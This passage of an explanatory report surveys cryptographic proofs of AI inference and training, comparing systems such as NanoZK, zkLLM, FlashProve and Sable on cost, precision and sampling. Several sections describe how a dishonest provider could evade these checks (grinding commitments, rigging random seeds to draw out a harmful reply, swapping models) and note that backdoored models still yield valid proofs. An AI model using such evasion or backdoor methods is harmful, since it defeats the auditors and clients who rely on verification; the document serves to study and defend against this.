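*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of a network separately and links the proofs with hashes. Proving one complete layer of width 128, meaning that 128 numbers represent each token, took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019 with 124 million weights, has 12 layers of width 768. Wang projects that proving all of them would take about 14 minutes on one GPU, or two minutes on 12 GPUs. The proofs would total about 83 kilobytes, and checking them one after another would take about six minutes.

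Other systems have proved computations by much larger models. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. That was impractical if every new token needed its own proof. *TopLoc* (2025) estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply this way would take about 23 days. Newer systems avoid this by proving a whole sequence at once.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, an open-source prototype that proved inference for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead as 70 to 95 times. Solberg's system, Sable, proves inference for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights.

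| System | Model | Work proved | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoZK (projected) | GPT-2 Small, 124 million weights | One pass | 14 minutes, one GPU | 83 KB |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds, one A100 | Under 200 KB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds, one H100 | 18.8 MB per request |
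| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds, one RTX PRO 6000 | 141 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 16,384 tokens | 397.5 seconds, one RTX PRO 6000 | 362 MB |

By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely token after the prompt, while a Sable proof covers every token of the reply, the rule for when to stop, and any random choices between tokens. But FlashProve hides the model's weights, whereas each Sable proof leaks a little about them. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them all, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also lists a commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights and produces proofs of 5 to 8 megabytes.

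Checking a proof takes much less work than producing one. One processor core verified Sable's 4,096-token proof in 18.8 seconds, without a GPU or the model's weights. The proof is too large to send with every chatbot answer, but an auditor could easily handle it.

Sable takes about 50 times as long to prove a 4,096-token request as to compute the answer. Solberg puts the cost of each proof at 6.4 cents, assuming a GPU price of $2.50 an hour. A bank that needed proofs for 10,000 loan decisions a month would pay $640. A chatbot operator with a million requests of the same length would pay $64,000 for proofs, compared with about $1,300 for inference. The bank could probably afford the proofs, but the chatbot operator would more likely choose attested hardware, which runs at close to normal speed.

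The chatbot's operator could also prove only a sample of the answers. Sable's model gives exactly one correct answer for each prompt and random seed, so the client can wait until it has the answers and then demand proofs for 1% of them. This adds about 50% to the computing bill, compared with about 5,000% for proving every answer. Sampling would almost certainly expose a provider that used a cheaper model for thousands of requests, but a provider that falsified one important answer would go undetected 99% of the time.

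### Models that round their numbers

The equations in a proof have to hold exactly, but language models normally use floating-point numbers, which machines can round differently even when they run the model correctly. There may therefore be no single correct result to prove.

Most designers therefore replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. They also have to keep those numbers below p, because an equation can hold modulo a prime even though it is false in ordinary arithmetic. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 70 equals 29. A provider could exploit such a case to prove a wrong result, so Solberg had to show that no equation in Sable allows this.

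The whole-number model is slightly less accurate. On a standard test text, the most likely next token differed between Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B and the original at 13.7% of positions. Scores fell from 83.2% to 81.8% on a broad multiple-choice exam and from 88.6% to 88.0% on school mathematics problems. More precision in one part of the attention calculation would remove about a third of the gap in text prediction, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30% to 68% longer. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) likewise recommends choosing the precision separately for each kind of operation.

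A provider that wants to prove every answer has to serve the whole-number model. If it serves the floating-point model but proves the whole-number one, the two will sometimes disagree, and then an honest provider will have no valid proof of its answer. *FlashProve-Next* adds that these failures could reveal information about the model's hidden calculations.

Simply allowing a small error in each equation could make the proof unsound. A false claim stays false from one round to the next under exact arithmetic, except with tiny probability, but under approximate arithmetic a dishonest provider can shrink its error a little in every round until it falls within the allowance. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, prevent this for a layered protocol like the one from 2008. They set the allowance for the last check first and work backwards, so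 that a large error in the output almost always leaves an error above the allowance at every later step. The number of digits their analysis requires grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The result is theoretical, and they have not applied it to a language model.

### Checking only some of the work

A client using NanoZK can save time by checking only some of a model's layers. If it checks six of 12 layers, chosen at random, it has a 50% chance of catching a provider that tampered with one layer of one answer. If the provider does this to ten answers, the chance of catching it at least once rises to 99.9%. But the client must choose the layers after the provider has committed to the results of all of them. Wang acknowledges that a provider that knows the choice in advance can tamper with the other layers undetected.

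Wang also suggests checking the layers where errors matter most. If the client checks half the layers, choosing them this way covers on average about ten percentage points more of the model's total sensitivity to errors than choosing at random. But the provider has the weights, so it could work out which layers these are and tamper with one that the client is unlikely to check. Random selection is safer if the provider may be malicious.

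Checking only part of the computation can take milliseconds. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to every intermediate value and then reveal the values along one path through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the client's check took 12.4 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a proof for the same model. Each check covers a tiny part of the computation, so a single altered value would usually go undetected.

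*FlashProve-Next* applies sampling to ordinary floating-point models. The provider commits to its intermediate results, then proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation fall within known rounding limits. The provider chooses the blocks by hashing its own commitments, so it could keep changing the commitments until the sample missed the bad blocks. The design accounts for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. If half the blocks are bad, the probability that 105 randomly chosen blocks include none of them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and the chance that any of 2⁶⁴ attempts succeeds is about 2⁻⁴¹.

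Under the default settings, a provider can skip almost half of the work, or replace almost half of the generated tokens, in every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to 10% takes 6.6 times as much proving work. The design is also not meant to stop a provider that does all the work and then changes a few words. Like the committed records of a model's internal activity, it mainly deters providers that want to save money.

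### Proving how a model was trained

Training repeats a similar calculation thousands or millions of times and updates the weights after each step. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a way to check training without proving every operation. The trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which examples it used in between. A verifier reruns some of the intervals and checks that each result matches the next saved weights, allowing for small differences from rounding. Jia and colleagues argued that forging such a record would take as much computation as honest training.

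Other researchers disproved this the following year. They started with a finished model, invented a series of earlier weights, and adjusted the training examples so that each rerun ended within the permitted distance. In 2023, a team that included Jia found forgeries that took a fraction of the computation that earlier ones did and worked across different settings of the check. They concluded that proving such a scheme secure would first require a better understanding of deep learning.

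If the arithmetic were exactly reproducible, as refereed delegation also requires, the verifier would not have to allow for rounding. But if it reran only some intervals, it would still miss tampering in the others.

Zero-knowledge proofs of training aim to guarantee every step of the training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Garg and colleagues with defining them. That paper's prototype trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later system, Kaizen, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

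Fine-tuning a language model with an adapter is easier to prove because most of the weights stay fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times of 16.8 seconds per step for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size, so proving 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. A client could then check the final proof, which is about 4 megabytes, in less than a fifth of a second. Xia and colleagues report that another system takes 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving a step in that system takes about 1,000 times as long as running it, and proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks.

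These times might be acceptable for a bank that fine-tunes a model once a year, but Liang and colleagues call it impractical, with current techniques, to prove every step of training a large language model from scratch.

One proposal is to prove a result of the training instead. The trainer commits to the finished weights before an auditor chooses test questions, so it can't tune the model to them. The trainer then proves the model's score on those questions without revealing the weights. The proofs for the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, regardless of how long the training had lasted. The proof does not show which data or method produced the model, and a backdoor would not affect the score unless a question triggered it.

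### Checking that a model is nearly the best possible

A good test score doesn't show whether another provider could have done much better. In 2021, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff studied how a client can check this with less data than it would need to train a model itself. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) credits them with starting this line of research.

One of their results concerns rules with many separate cut-offs. Suppose the bank divides applicants into d occupations and wants a minimum income for each. Let opt be the lowest error rate that any such set of cut-offs achieves on the population of applicants. Snoogle proposes a set h, and the bank questions Snoogle and tests its answers against a random sample of past applications. Whatever Snoogle does, the probability that the bank accepts a set with

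error(h) > 2 × opt + ε

is at most δ, where the bank chooses ε and δ in advance. For fixed ε and δ, the bank needs a number of examples that grows as √d, apart from logarithmic factors. To learn nearly optimal cut-offs by itself, it would need a number that grows at least in proportion to d. With 100 times as many occupations, the bank would need roughly ten times as many examples to check Snoogle's answer, but at least 100 times as many to find its own.

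The bank needs fewer examples because Snoogle describes how the applications are distributed, and testing a description takes fewer examples than working one out. The guarantee is fairly loose, though. If the best possible cut-offs misclassify 5% of applicants, the bank may accept a set that misclassifies slightly more than 10%. The same researchers proved that, for some other families of rules, checking takes almost as many examples as learning, and they did not offer a method for large neural networks.

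These protocols do not require the client to know how the provider found the model, so a bank that could not have specified the training can still use them. But they limit the average error, which a backdoor that affects one application in a billion barely changes.

### Who chooses the random numbers

A proof of training can be valid even if the provider rigged its random numbers, as in the cosine backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent this. All three take the choice of random numbers away from the provider, but they depend on details of timing.

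The client can choose a short random seed and require the provider to expand it with a public pseudorandom generator. The proof then covers the expansion as well as the training. The client should reveal the seed only after the provider has committed to the data, the program and its settings. Otherwise the provider could try many small changes to the program and keep the one that gives it the most useful result with that seed.

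If the provider draws the random numbers itself, it has to prove that it drew them properly. The seed has to come from something the provider could not choose or predict, such as a public lottery held after the provider committed to the program. Otherwise, even with a good generator, the provider could try a million seeds and keep its favourite.

Several parties can also draw the seed together. Snoogle commits to a random string s, the bank sends its own random string t, and Snoogle reveals s. The seed is the bitwise XOR of the two strings, so it is random if either party chose its string honestly. This helps when a regulator also has to trust the classifier but may not trust a seed that the bank chose alone. Snoogle could still stop after seeing the seed and ask to start again, so the others should treat this as a failure and limit its attempts.

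Random numbers also matter during inference, because language models often choose each word partly at random. If a model would produce a particular harmful command once in 1,000 answers, a provider that controls the random seed could run it about 1,000 times and return that answer with a valid proof. Sable prevents this by deriving the seed from a number the client supplies. *FlashProve-Next* explicitly does not protect against such repeated attempts.

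### Bad data, backdoored models and readable prompts

A proof of execution doesn't show that the data or the method was sound. The *BadNets* backdoors came mostly from ordinary training on poisoned examples, so a dishonest trainer could prove every step of such a run. A commitment to the data helps investigators later because the trainer can't replace the examples after making it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a system called ZkAudit in which the trainer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask a question about the data and receive an answer with a proof, but has to know what to ask.

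A proof of inference has the same limit. If the committed model contains a backdoor, running it correctly will carry out the hidden behaviour, and the proof will be valid. The commitment must also be to the model the client paid for. *Hollow-LLM Attack* points out that some proofs show only that the provider knows some private weights that fit the public architecture and produce the answer. Anyone can calculate an open model's commitment from its published weights and compare it with the provider's, but for a private model the client has to rely on the maker or an auditor to confirm which model was committed.

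A commitment to a private model still stops Snoogle from answering the bank's tests with a good classifier and using a worse one for live applications, because the bank can require the same commitment in both cases. It also reveals when an honest provider updates its model without telling customers.

None of these proofs keeps the client's data secret from the provider. They are called "zero knowledge" because they hide the provider's weights from the client. Wang states that in NanoZK the provider reads the prompt, as it would in any ordinary service. A client who also wants secrecy has to add encryption or attested hardware. Computing on encrypted data is already very slow, even without a proof that the provider did it correctly.

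### Buying computing power and buying expertise

How much these gaps matter depends on why the client hired a provider. Suppose the bank has its own data scientists but too few processors. They choose the data, write the training program and draw the seed, and Snoogle only runs it. If the proof passes verification, the bank has the model it would have trained itself, except for the tiny chance that a false proof passed. Snoogle has no opportunity to plant a backdoor, although it can still read the loan files.

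A bank without data scientists is buying expertise, so Snoogle chooses the network, cleans the data and decides when the model is good enough. Snoogle can prove that it followed its own instructions, but the bank can't tell whether Snoogle chose those instructions honestly. Methods that evaluate the finished model suit this bank better, such as a proven score on new questions or, for simple rules, a comparison with the best possible error rate. They can show that Snoogle did competent work, but they don't rule out a backdoor.

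The bank could split the job by paying one firm to write the training program and another to run it, with a random seed drawn only after the program is fixed. The firm that runs the program could not add anything of its own, but the firm that wrote it could still hide something in the data or the design. The bank would depend on other experts to find it by reviewing the program before training begins.

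Someone who uses a hosted language model is usually buying both the trained model and the computation that runs it. The model's maker chose the training data and method, and few clients could have specified either. A proof of inference can show these clients that a reseller did not substitute a cheaper model or alter an answer, but they still have to trust the company that trained the model.
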